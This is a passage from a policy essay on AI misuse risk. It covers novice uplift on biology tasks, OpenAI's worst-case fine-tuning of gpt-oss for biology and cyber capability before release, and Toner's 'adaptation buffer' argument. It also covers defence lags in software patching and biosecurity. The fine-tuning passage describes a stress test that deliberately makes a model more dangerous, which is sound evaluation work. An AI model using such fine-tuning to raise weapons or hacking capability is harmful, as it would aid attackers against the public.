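Models seem to help novices much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper reports this as a 4.16-fold improvement, apparently comparing odds, though the percentages differ by a factor of about 3.4. The models made no clear difference on one virology test that required long answers.

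According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models first matched its expert baseline for open-ended questions in chemistry and biology in 2024, and later exceeded it by up to 60%. Together, these results suggest that a lack of written knowledge is a smaller obstacle than it used to be, but a lack of practical laboratory skill still stops most novices. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models, so the best evidence on practical work is over a year old.

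### Why OpenAI released gpt-oss

OpenAI had to judge marginal risk when it released its open-weight gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025, since it couldn't filter requests or ban users afterwards. It had removed hazardous material, especially on biology, from the pretraining data. But data filtering offers little protection once someone supplies the missing facts, so OpenAI also tested what an attacker could modify the models to do.

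In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking exercises.

The fine-tuned model was less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its High threshold in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it didn't substantially advance what was already available. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release the model.

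On Epoch AI's general capability index, gpt-oss-120b, the larger version, scores 140.8. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Alibaba had released 11 days earlier, scores 145.8. The margins of error overlap, and the index doesn't measure dangerous skills in particular.

Testing a deliberately worsened version was sensible, because an attacker wouldn't be limited to the version OpenAI released. But comparing each model only with those already available allows risk to build up. If every new open-weight model is 5% more dangerous than the last, the risk doubles after about 15 releases, although no single developer has added much. A fixed limit, like OpenAI's High threshold, guards against this. Requiring a model to pass both tests would therefore be safer than accepting either one alone.

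The test also used only the methods available in 2025. Better fine-tuning or tools could make the same weights more dangerous later, when OpenAI can no longer withdraw them.

### Using the lag to prepare

If open-weight models catch up within months, restricting a closed model mainly delays access to the same help. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues that governments and companies should plan for a temporary delay instead of trying to permanently stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. She is responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other malicious people.

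Toner argues that governments can watch the few organisations able to train the most advanced model, because doing so keeps getting more expensive. But the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid, falls quickly once someone has reached it. She compares this to a world in which making a nuclear weapon took less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. Controls would become both more intrusive and less effective.

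Research by Epoch AI supports her point about cost. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of the most advanced models within a year.

Toner calls the time between the first dangerous model and the point when equivalent models become widespread an "adaptation buffer". A government could use this time to tighten the screening of DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring, and help hospitals and power companies improve their security. She supports delaying the release of open-weight equivalents to lengthen the buffer. Better forecasts of dangerous capabilities would also let people start preparing sooner.

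*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability that has spread to a given extent. It divides adaptive measures into those that avoid harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. In a cyberattack on a hospital, for example, a law might deter the attacker, software might block the intrusion, and backups might restore the records. The paper recommends adaptation alongside restrictions, partly because restrictions become harder to maintain as more developers build advanced models.

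Toner admits that her strategy could fail if the buffer is too short, the preparations are too difficult, or several new threats arrive at once.

### Where defence takes longer

Software seems well suited to this strategy, because vetted defenders can look for flaws early and a company can send each fix to millions of computers. But some organisations are slow to install them. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, told The Next Web that a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The Firefox test adds to this concern, since attackers can now use an open-weight model after a fix is published but before it reaches users' computers.

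In biology, many defences take longer to put in place than the lags measured so far. The first Covid-19 vaccines were authorised about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, and that was exceptionally fast. Nobody can prepare a specific vaccine against a virus that doesn't exist yet, so people have to prepare with more general measures. These can be slow too. The White House ordered a revision of the DNA screening rules in May 2025, and it may still be unfinished.

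Restrictions on AI help with biological weapons may be worth keeping after the same help is available elsewhere. If the possible harm is large enough, preventing even 1% of it may justify a restriction, provided that the restriction is narrow and leaves most biology questions alone. The argument is weaker for cybersecurity, where a lasting restriction would keep hindering defenders while attackers used open-weight models.

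The biological lag may also be longer than the one for cybersecurity. AISI measured only cybersecurity and says its results don't support conclusions about other capabilities. The difficulty of laboratory work also gives defenders some extra time. In Hong and colleagues' trial, about 95% of the participants who could use models failed to complete the central tasks, even though they were given the equipment. That protection will weaken if models get better at teaching practical skills, and it does much less to stop a trained biologist.

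But Toner's objection applies to biology too. A restriction on closed models loses most of its value once someone releases an equally capable open-weight model, so keeping it effective would require open-weight developers to cooperate. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models doesn't appear to cover open-weight models so far.
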